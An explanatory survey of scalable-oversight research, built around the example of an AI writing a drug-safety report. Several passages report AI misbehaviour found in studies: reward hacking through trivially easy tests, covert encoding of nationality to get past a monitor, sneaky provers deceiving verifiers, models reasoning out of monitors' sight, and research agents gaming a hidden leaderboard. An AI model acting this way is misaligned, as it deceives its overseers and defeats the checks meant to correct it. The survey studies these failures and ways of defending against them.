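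In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found a way to keep some of the benefit and avoid most of this harm. At Google DeepMind, they had raters mark 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

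People still did better than the AI on the sentences it rated least consistently. Jain and colleagues ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure is slightly inflated, because Jain and colleagues picked the cut-off from among those that worked best on the same sentences.

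They then tried nine kinds of help on the hard sentences, with a separate group of raters for each. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. Only one version clearly helped. It showed search results and quotations from web pages, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, and raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% with no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. With a larger group of raters using this version, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

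Some of that last gain probably came from practice. The assisted raters came from a pool that had taken part in earlier rounds, whereas the unassisted votes came from the first round. In a later round, practised raters without assistance brought overall accuracy to 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people's judgments worse. Assistance that helps beginners can hinder more skilled raters, so developers would need to keep testing it.

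These results suggest that the drug reviewer's assistant should quote the footnote and the patient counts without giving its opinion of the drug. That works only if the assistant picks the right passages. This choice is also a judgement, and the reviewer is less likely to notice it than a stated opinion.

### Weak critics for stronger models

A critic can also address the AI that did the work instead of the human evaluator. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a stronger one, which then revised its answer. They reasoned that a weak supervisor might give a useful hint, such as pointing out a missing condition, even if it could not solve the problem or judge the answer.

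Critiques raised the strong model's accuracy from 61.6% to 72.1% on an instruction-following test, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions. A different pair of models solved 45 of 60 competition mathematics problems instead of 43.

Some of this improvement may come from having a second try. When the strong model could make 16 attempts at each instruction task, it got at least one right 77.8% of the time without critiques and 90.8% with them. Jin and colleagues then gave it critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, where such critiques were available. It still scored 88.0%, so the content of the critiques can't explain most of the gain. But on the science questions, harmful critiques removed the benefit, lowering the score from 90.4% to 83.3%, slightly below the 83.8% without critiques.

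They also trained the strong model to answer as if it had received a critique. It learned only from critiques that passed a separate check for usefulness and led to a correct revised answer. Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round of training.

The filter seriously limits the method's use for oversight because it needs the correct answers. For a new drug, nobody could say which critiques had led to a correct report. The experiment shows that a strong model can learn from a weak critic's hints once someone has sorted the good hints from the bad, but an overseer would struggle to do that sorting.

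### Replacing the evaluator

Constitutional AI takes AI assistance close to its limit. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed it at Anthropic to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label them. They wrote principles in plain language, and a model criticised its own answers against these principles, revised the answers and learned from the revisions. An AI judge then chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and these choices replaced human ones in the reinforcement learning. People still provided the comparisons used to train helpfulness.

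A regulator could write the principle that a safety report must account for every patient who entered a trial, and an AI judge could apply it to thousands of drafts a day, replacing thousands of human ratings. But if the judge accepts a table that lists 300 missing patients as "other", it will repeat that mistake in every similar draft, and no person will be reading them. A principle also can't cover a problem its writers didn't think of.

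The process still needs people, since someone has to write the principles. Jain and colleagues add that people are right by definition about what they want. An AI may predict their answers well in familiar situations but will need to consult them in new ones.

How long such a judge stays reliable during training is a separate question. Wang, whose small models learned to fool judges of school arithmetic, wanted to know whether the speed depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's or on the quality of the judge itself. The October 2026 study covers 12 pairings of two policies with eight judges. For each, Wang calculated how much of its initial resistance the judge lost:

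resistance lost = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ and F are the shares of wrong answers the judge accepts before and during training. A judge that goes from accepting 16% to accepting 47% has lost 31/84, or 37%.

In a comparison that Wang specified in advance, a judge about six times the size of its policy lost half its resistance after roughly 26 training steps, while a judge about five times the size of its policy took roughly 90. This suggests that the gap in ability doesn't determine how quickly resistance falls, since the judge with the bigger lead should then have lasted at least as long. The judge that lasted longer had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. Across all 12 pairings, better judges also tended to lose less of their resistance in the end (a rank correlation of −0.69).

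A judge's size alone was a poor predictor of its quality. Three judges of similar size from different model families lost 37%, 67% and 85% of their resistance to the same policy. Even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

Twelve pairings can't settle the question, partly because Wang calculates the gap from the same measure of judge quality. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve the problems about as well as the policy could. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the systems they oversee, which are the main concern of scalable oversight. Still, it gives developers a reason to test the judge they plan to use, and to keep testing it during training, because a large lead over the policy may not protect the judge.

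### Who checks the assistant?

Critics of this approach argue that it moves the problem from the report to the assistant, because a person who can't judge a report without an assistant has no clear reason to trust the assistant. Recursive reward modelling makes this worry more serious, because the person does a smaller share of the evaluation at each stage. By the time the reviewer grades a whole drug report, almost everything they know about it may come from systems that earlier assistants helped to train.

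The objection is weaker for the problems an assistant points out, which the reviewer can check, than for the flaws it leaves out. If the assistant raises no problems, the reviewer has nothing to check and can't tell from the silence whether the report is sound or the assistant missed or withheld a flaw.

Developers can test how often an assistant fails to point out flaws by giving it reports with known flaws, as Saunders and colleagues did with summaries and McAleese and colleagues did with code. If the assistant finds all of 300 planted flaws, the developers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of flaws of that kind, because an assistant that missed 1% would find all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). They can also include sound reports to measure how often it invents flaws.

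The guarantee covers only the kinds of flaw that were planted. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to spot. Testers can't plant types of flaw they haven't thought of, and a report-writing AI trained against the assistant will tend to drift towards flaws the tests don't cover. A capable assistant might also behave well only when it recognises a test. Jain and colleagues cite possible sabotage as a reason not to hand rating over to AI completely. Mixing planted flaws into ordinary work would make tests harder to recognise, but the planted cases would have to look real.

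Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes a way to produce many more known answers. Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, wants to train an assistant that answers questions about another AI model, such as whether it deliberately underperforms in tests. The assistant would turn each question into a short program. In Steinhardt's example, the program gives a model 20 coding tasks, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without it. An AI judge scores the replies from 0 to 10, and the program checks whether the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

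Running the program gives the correct answer, so Transluce could train the assistant to predict the results of huge numbers of such programs without human labels. The finished assistant would also supply the program, so a person could run it and look at the data themselves.

The same idea could work for the drug report's author. Developers could give it data from 20 invented trials, tell it in half of them that someone will check the dropouts, and count how often its safety tables omit the dropouts. That would show whether the author tends to leave out inconvenient patients, but not whether it did so in the report under review.

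Steinhardt's claim that training data of this kind can never be wrong is true of what happened when the program ran, but the program may still be a poor version of the question. A model might ignore an obvious label and respond to subtler signs of a test, and the AI judge that scores the replies also makes errors. Transluce published the plan in July 2026 as a research vision to test in stages, so it remains unknown how well the assistant would answer questions that nobody has already turned into a program.

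## Can AI be made to produce work that is easy to check?

Under a *checkability constraint*, the AI gets no reward for work the reviewer can't verify alone, even if the work is excellent. This changes the report the AI produces, whereas an assistant helps the reviewer cope with a difficult report.

A regulator could, for example, require every patient in the drug trials' enrolment register to appear exactly once in the report, either in the safety tables or in a list of exclusions with a reason. A short program could check this in seconds. The author would have to list the 300 missing patients, so the reviewer would no longer need to find the footnote on page 140. The program would ignore the report's prose, so more persuasive writing wouldn't help the author pass.

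The author could still give a false reason, such as "moved away", and the program would accept it. To catch this, somebody would have to compare the reasons with hospital records, so the rule makes only one part of the report easy to check.

The strictest constraint is to accept only formal proofs that a computer can check. A looser one is to reward the AI for steps that an overseer can recognize as sensible, and the loosest is to require an explanation that a less capable reader can follow. Looser constraints cover more kinds of work, but the checks are less reliable.

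### Proofs that a computer can check

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. It concerns the *permanent*, a number calculated from a square grid of other numbers. The proofs show that calculating the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of operations that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid, so no such method is efficient for large grids.

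Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI writes the definitions, statement and proof, and Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this certifies the proofs well beyond what mathematicians normally demand of a journal article.

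Nobody even has to read the proof. A proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis from the same month runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

But a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Suppose the Lean definition of a "method" in VP ≠ VNP had accidentally left out multiplication. No method could then calculate the permanent of a large grid, so the statement would be true for a trivial reason, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Lean's conventions can also mislead people. For natural numbers, which can't be negative, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something different in Lean.

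Aaronson expects people who doubt the new proofs to seize on places where the Lean text deviates slightly from the written version. Such a deviation matters if it changes the statement or a definition the statement uses, but the proof still holds if Lean reaches the intended statement through slightly different steps.

The overseer should be especially careful when the same AI writes both the statement and the proof. If training rewards any proof that Lean accepts, the AI can get more reward by making the statement easier to prove. The statement is much shorter than the proof, so someone who knows the subject can usually check it.

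Most tasks have no formal statement of what counts as correct. Nobody has a formal definition of a safe drug, because safety depends on how much harm is acceptable for how much benefit, and for whom. Even with a definition, a proof checker such as Lean could show only that a conclusion follows from the trial data, not that a nurse recorded the side effects correctly. Software is an intermediate case. Programmers can prove that a program sorts a list correctly, but they would struggle to write down everything that makes a medical records system good.

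### Rewarding the steps

When no formal statement exists, an overseer can still ask the AI for step-by-step work and judge each step. *Process supervision* rewards the steps of a solution, whereas *outcome supervision* rewards only the final result. Outcome supervision therefore rewards mistakes when the result is right by luck, for instance because two mistakes cancel out.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics. Some models learned from whether their final answers were right, while others learned by imitating step-by-step solutions written by people. Each model made 96 attempts at a problem. The researchers chose among them either by taking the most common answer or by scoring the attempts with a reward model trained on final answers.

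| What the model learned from | How researchers chose an attempt | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human steps | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human steps | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Learning from steps barely changed how often the final answer was right, but it greatly reduced the number of right answers reached through faulty reasoning. The figures in the last column are rough because human raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. The 12.4%, for example, would be 2.1% if errors counted only when both raters saw them, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

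Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on final answers agreed more closely with people's labels for individual steps than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. Training a policy on its scores cut the rate of faulty reasoning to 5.5%, without any human labels for steps. Perhaps it was easier to learn what sound arithmetic looks like than to predict which unsound solutions would happen to reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to this set of problems.

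Labels for individual steps also improved the answers on harder problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) collected about 800,000 human judgements of steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems and used them to train a reward model, which then picked one solution from 1,860 attempts at each problem. It picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the gap between them may not be due to step labels alone, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that controlled for this difference.

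Today's models can solve these problems easily, so the experiments now matter mainly as evidence about the two kinds of feedback. Mathematics is also an easy test for both kinds, because it has known answers and steps that a person can judge one at a time. In a drug report, every step might look reasonable even though an early choice was made to produce a later result.

### Judging a step before its results are known

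In ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards also reinforce the earlier steps that led to them. This is how a model learns to plan, but it can also learn to set up a trick this way. Suppose the drug report's author first decides whether to count the dropouts and then writes the report, and the reviewer scores each stage from 0 to 1.

| First decision | Score for the decision | Score for the finished report | Total |
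|---|---|---|---|
| Count the dropouts | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Leave them out | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The reviewer prefers counting the dropouts, but leaving them out makes the drug look safer and the report more convincing. Ordinary training adds up the scores, so the author learns to leave the dropouts out.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed training each step only on its own score. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is *myopic*, or short-sighted, because later rewards don't affect earlier steps. The approval is far-sighted because the overseer scores a step partly by how useful it is likely to be later. For each step, training maximises

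immediate reward + overseer's approval of the step

In the example, training compares 0.8 with 0.6, and the author learns to count the dropouts. The reviewer only has to judge correctly that counting the dropouts is the better plan, and doesn't have to notice that the finished report is misleading.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another if the program passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass, such as tests that all had the same correct output. Its measured reward went up, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had kept back. With the same rewards, MONA led to a lower measured reward but better programs.

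In another setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model stopped triggering the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described one Welsh teacher's finances as "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the applicant had very little disposable income. Models trained with MONA didn't do this, and they scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

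In the third setting, a simple grid world, an agent could score twice by blocking a camera with one box. The agent learned this trick when training let it plan far enough ahead, but not under MONA.

MONA only works if the approval doesn't depend on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring the loan summaries by the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from them. The hidden signals came back, because a summary that hinted at nationality led to better decisions and so earned a better score. An overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan seems good before seeing how well it scores.

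The method also can't stop cheating that takes a single step. For instance, MONA wouldn't discourage an AI from writing a program that contains a list of the expected test answers. If the AI wrote all 200 pages of the drug report in one step, MONA would give no protection. Overseers need to make each step small enough to judge accurately, which gets harder as the systems become more capable. Under MONA, the AI still has an incentive to make a bad step look good.

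An overseer who rewards only steps that look sensible will miss some brilliant ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder but later recognised as excellent. Farquhar and colleagues say that training with MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move. Rewarding the result was safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. In a drug trial, the overseer can't tell whether an incomprehensible plan that earns a high score is a discovery or exploits a flaw in the scoring. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose tricks people could still usually catch and correct.

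### Explanations for a weaker reader

The loosest constraint requires only an explanation that a less capable reader can check. This property is called *legibility*, and models can lose it during training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded a large OpenAI model only for getting school mathematics problems right. Its answers improved, but its solutions grew longer, repeated the work in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did on solutions from less heavily trained versions of the model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

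To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model in a *prover-verifier game*. The large model, or prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. Each round has the same stages:

1. The verifier trains on a mixture of right and wrong solutions and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either *helpful* or *sneaky*. Training rewards the helpful prover for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that it finds convincing.
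3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in this round is less likely to work in the next.

Both models then start again from their original state, and only the collection of solutions carries over.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and concluded that the father was 75. The helpful prover began to work out each person's age separately and in order, which makes both kinds of mistake easier to spot.

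The ideal result would be both complete and sound. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always gives right solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that no sneaky prover of the same type can get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a perfect equilibrium of the game has both properties, but only for a prover that could write any possible solution, and they can't guarantee that training reaches it. In practice, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier as the rounds went on.

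The benefit also carried over to people, although no person had taken part in the training. With each round, human checkers became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions, and they eventually judged them as well as they had judged the original model's. In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as flawed, people also got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The game may therefore train a model to deceive skillfully as well as to explain clearly, and here the same model played both provers with different instructions.

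The game also worked only when the verifier had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and when the two models were the same size, the verifier didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues didn't tune every setting, so these limits could change. But if the lower limit is real, a reader can be too weak for any explanation to help, and people might one day be that weak compared with AI.

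For the drug report, the main obstacle is that the game needs correct answers to decide which solutions to reward. Developers could play it with reports on older drugs whose safety is well established and hope that the habit of writing clearly carries over to new drugs. A reviewer might also find 200 clear pages harder to follow than a few clear lines of arithmetic.

### Checking a sample

A reviewer can get good evidence about an argument without following all of it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a procedure in which an AI makes a claim and a person with limited time asks for details and checks them. The procedure borrows from the interactive proofs of complexity theory, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, but it also allows for mistakes by the person. The AI must answer in a form that the person can compare with fixed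 records.

Suppose the author claims that the safety tables cover every patient, and the reviewer tests this by drawing names at random from the enrolment register. For each name, the author has to show where the patient appears. If 300 of the 4,000 patients are missing, each draw has a 7.5% chance of finding one. If the reviewer also carries out each check correctly at least 99% of the time, then

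chance that one check misses the problem ≤ 1 − 0.99 × 0.075 ≈ 0.926

If all 39 checks pass, the chance that the reviewer missed the problem every time is at most 0.926³⁹, or about 5%. At five minutes each, the checks take a little over three hours. The author's cleverness doesn't matter, because the author can't influence which names come up or what the register contains.

The guarantee for an honest author is weaker. One failed check is enough to reject the claim, so the reviewer's mistakes accumulate as they do in decomposition. Even if the author always produces the right records, the guaranteed chance of acceptance is 0.99³⁹, or about 68%, and more checks would lower it further.

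Random checks are also poor at finding rare flaws. If only one patient were missing, the reviewer would need about 12,000 checks for the same assurance. The reviewer will often have a hunch about where to look, and Zhang and colleagues show how to combine hunches with random checks. If each check has a 50% chance of being random and otherwise follows a hunch, the guarantee takes 80 checks, or nearly seven hours, even if the hunches find nothing.

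Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the procedure on people, but they simulated a looser version in which one language model questioned another about its answers to difficult exam questions. For some pairs of models but not others, the answers that weren't revised under questioning were more accurate than the rest. The mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to these simulations because exam answers don't come with a register to draw names from.

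### What does checkability cost?

All these constraints rest on the assumptions that correct work on a task has a form the overseer can check and that requiring this form has few drawbacks. If correct work has no such form, the constraint rules it out. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which most people do easily but can't justify in words. Some drug risks appear only after years of use, so an earlier report can't contain evidence of them, however it is written.

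Training AI to produce work that is easy to check can make it much less accurate, even where a checkable form exists. The prover-verifier game improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% for the game and 80% for rewarding correct answers alone. Researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*. A company has an obvious reason to prefer the more accurate system, and the other system's extra wrong answers can do harm even if they are easier to catch.

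Part of this loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem however works best and training another to write the solution up for the reader. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. Their solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the rewritten solutions 56.9%. Their own version of the original game, in which one model did both jobs, reached only 22.3%. They acknowledge that it may have done badly partly because the prover had no room to think before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

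If the solver wrongly concludes that a drug is safe, a translator that always keeps the solver's conclusion will write a clear report in favour of an unsafe drug. Kim and Lee's training discourages very convincing write-ups of wrong answers, but it requires the correct answers.

### When the explanation leaves something out

A translated solution doesn't show how the solver reached its answer. That is fine if the reader can check every step, because a solution's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. It is a problem if overseers treat the written reasoning as a record of what the AI was doing and why.

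Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which models' explanations left out things that had influenced their answers. In another example, anyone could read the loan summaries, but the monitor never detected the message they carried.

Recent evidence suggests that this problem is growing. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One change, described in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), is that models can now solve harder problems without writing out any working. An overseer who reads such a model's written working may therefore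 see only some of its reasoning, and may miss the part that matters.

This matters little for formal proofs, because Lean checks only the proof, not the thinking behind it. Random checks against a fixed register are safe for the same reason. Process supervision is more vulnerable, because an overseer can approve only the steps the AI writes down. If a model can do most of a task without writing out its steps, rewarding good written steps may teach it to produce a plausible account of a decision it reached another way.

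In the drug report, the reviewer might follow a clear and correct explanation of the main statistical analysis without learning that the author had tried 20 analyses and reported the most favourable. If each analysis independently had a 5% chance of making a harmful drug look safe, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 did. Improving the explanation wouldn't reveal the other 19 analyses, so the reviewer would need a log of every analysis the author ran, kept by software that the author can't edit.

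## Can models learn the right behaviour from limited trusted data?

Decomposition, debate, AI assistance and checkability constraints all require somebody to judge at least part of the drug report. With generalization, developers instead train a model on labels they already have, then rely on it to judge the cases nobody can label.

For drug safety, developers could collect 1,000 old reports on drugs that doctors have prescribed for decades. Regulators mostly know which of those drugs were safe, so developers can mark each report as right or wrong without rereading it. If many of the misleading reports omitted patients who dropped out of the study, a model trained on the marked reports might learn to look for missing patients.

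Such *trusted data* cover only a few settled cases, which are probably easier than the new one because obvious harms come to light first. If nobody noticed the harm in a case, that case is labelled safe. Developers could get more labels by having reviewers spend a day on each of 50,000 newer reports, but many of those labels would be wrong. Debate or an assistant could improve them, though some errors would remain. More than one rule will fit either set of labels, and the developers have to hope that the model learns the one they meant.

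### A weak teacher and a strong student

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a model is trained on labels that are often wrong. They trained a small model, the teacher, on the correct answers to half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. To estimate the best performance the student could reach, they also trained the same large model on the correct answers.

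The student nearly always did better than its teacher, even though it could have simply learned to copy it. This effect is called *weak-to-strong generalization*. The gain varied a lot between tasks.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Letting the student disagree with the teacher |
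| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to about 0.4 when teacher and student were closer in size | Teaching a chain of models, each somewhat larger than the last |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

The last row matters most for oversight because RLHF relies on this kind of prediction. Burns and colleagues took the result as a sign that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for systems far more capable than people. They didn't train a policy against any of their preference models. A student that beats its teacher on ordinary answers might still fail when training pushes a policy towards answers the student misjudges.

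PGR compares the student with the teacher, so it doesn't show whether training on the teacher's labels helped the student. In chess, some large models trained this way by much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without the training.

### Letting the student disagree

The biggest improvement on the language questions came from a change to the *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce. Normally the loss measures how far the student's answer is from the teacher's label. Burns and colleagues added a second term for how far it is from the student's own verdict. This has the same effect as training the student towards a mixture:

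target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own verdict

The student's verdict is its current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. If the teacher gives an old drug report a 60% chance of being right but the student strongly favours "wrong", the student's verdict is 0. With α = 0.75, the target is then 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 0% = 15%, whereas ordinary training would use 60%. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn the task from the teacher.

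For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this *confidence loss* raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It helped less when teacher and student were close in size, and sometimes did harm. It also strengthens any confident mistake the student already makes. Another limitation is that the rounding step counts exactly half of each batch as "yes". That was reasonable for test sets with equal numbers of each answer, but for drug reports, developers would have to estimate the right share from the same unreliable labels.

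### How can a student beat its teacher?

Part of the explanation is that a large model has already learned a great deal before it sees the teacher's labels. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to show the model that it should report this, which they can do even if some of them are wrong.

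The teacher's mistakes also have to be hard to copy. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem about models that estimate numbers:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The *misfit* is how far the student's answers remain from the teacher's labels after training. All three quantities are average squared differences.

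Suppose two reports describe the same drug, which causes a serious side effect in 4% of patients. The teacher estimates 2% from the first report and 5% from the second. The student can represent only one rate per drug, so it learns 3.5%, the best fit to both labels. The teacher's mean squared error is (2² + 1²) / 2 = 2.5, and the misfit between student and teacher is (1.5² + 1.5²) / 2 = 2.25. The student's error is 0.5² = 0.25, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit. If the teacher had estimated 2% both times, the student would have learned 2% and been no more accurate than the teacher.

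Developers can measure misfit without knowing the correct answers, so in principle they could use it to predict how much a student has improved. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, the gain matched the misfit closely. The theorem applies only if the student can express the correct answer and fits the teacher's labels as well as it can, so disagreement caused by bad training doesn't count. The answers available to the student must also form a *convex* set, meaning that any blend of two of them is available too. This holds if training adjusts only the last layer of the network, but developers often adjust all of it. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, which includes verdicts like "right" and "wrong", and partly relaxes the convexity condition.

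*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains the same effect by how the student treats similar cases. Suppose the teacher wrongly approves one drug report but correctly rejects nine similar ones. A student that treats similar reports alike can't copy the mistake without also approving some of the nine, so it fits the labels best by rejecting all ten. This requires mislabelled cases to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, a condition known as *expansion*. If the teacher never compares patient numbers and therefore approves all ten reports, the student will learn to approve them too.

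Which cases count as similar depends on the student. In an example from Lang and colleagues, the teacher labels a text positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves other texts unlabelled. A student that only counts words can copy these rules perfectly and learn nothing about the other texts. If the student instead starts from a good representation of what sentences mean, it does better than the rules and also does reasonably well on texts with neither word.

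Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. But students started to copy mistakes if training went on too long. Stopping each run at its best point would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on the language questions, but developers can find that point only if they have the correct answers. Theoretical bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also support stopping early, and show that the teacher's quality limits the student.

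### AI agents look for better methods

Researchers can score a weak-to-strong method automatically when they have the correct answers, which makes the problem suitable for automated research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents had to get a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which chat answers people preferred, using labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Burns and colleagues had the least success on this type of task.

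Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, started from a different vague suggestion, and shared code and findings with the others. Together they used about 800 hours of agent time, which cost roughly $18,000. Without the different suggestions, they soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress.

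Several of their best methods work a little like the confidence loss, because they compare the teacher's labels with signals from the student. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, found a direction inside the student that consistently separated the two answers, without using any labels. It then used the teacher's labels to decide which end of that direction meant "better", and trained mostly on examples where the direction and the labels agreed.

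The agents also tried to game the score. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the hidden answers from the change in score. Some trained many models with different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

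Even without deliberate cheating, the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because unlimited scoring lets agents select methods that happen to suit one test. The results on new tasks are better evidence. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where the human-tuned methods had mostly scored around 0.2. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later project on other alignment problems, Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the agents' methods still improved scores on it.

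The researchers also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but in their technical report, Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the best method. Wen and colleagues think the gain was small because the student's own preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels, perhaps because the researchers asked for those preferences too simply.

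The agents could not have run their search directly on new drug reports, because computing a PGR requires the correct verdicts. Developers would have to find a method using questions with known answers and hope it also works where the answers are unknown.

### From easy cases to hard ones

The 1,000 settled drug reports have the opposite weakness to the teacher's labels. Their labels are mostly right, but they cover easier cases than the new one. *Easy-to-hard generalization* means that a model trained on easy cases also does well on hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) measures it with a version of PGR that takes the untrained model as the baseline and training on hard examples as the ceiling. A positive score therefore means that training on easy examples helped, which avoids the problem with the chess results.

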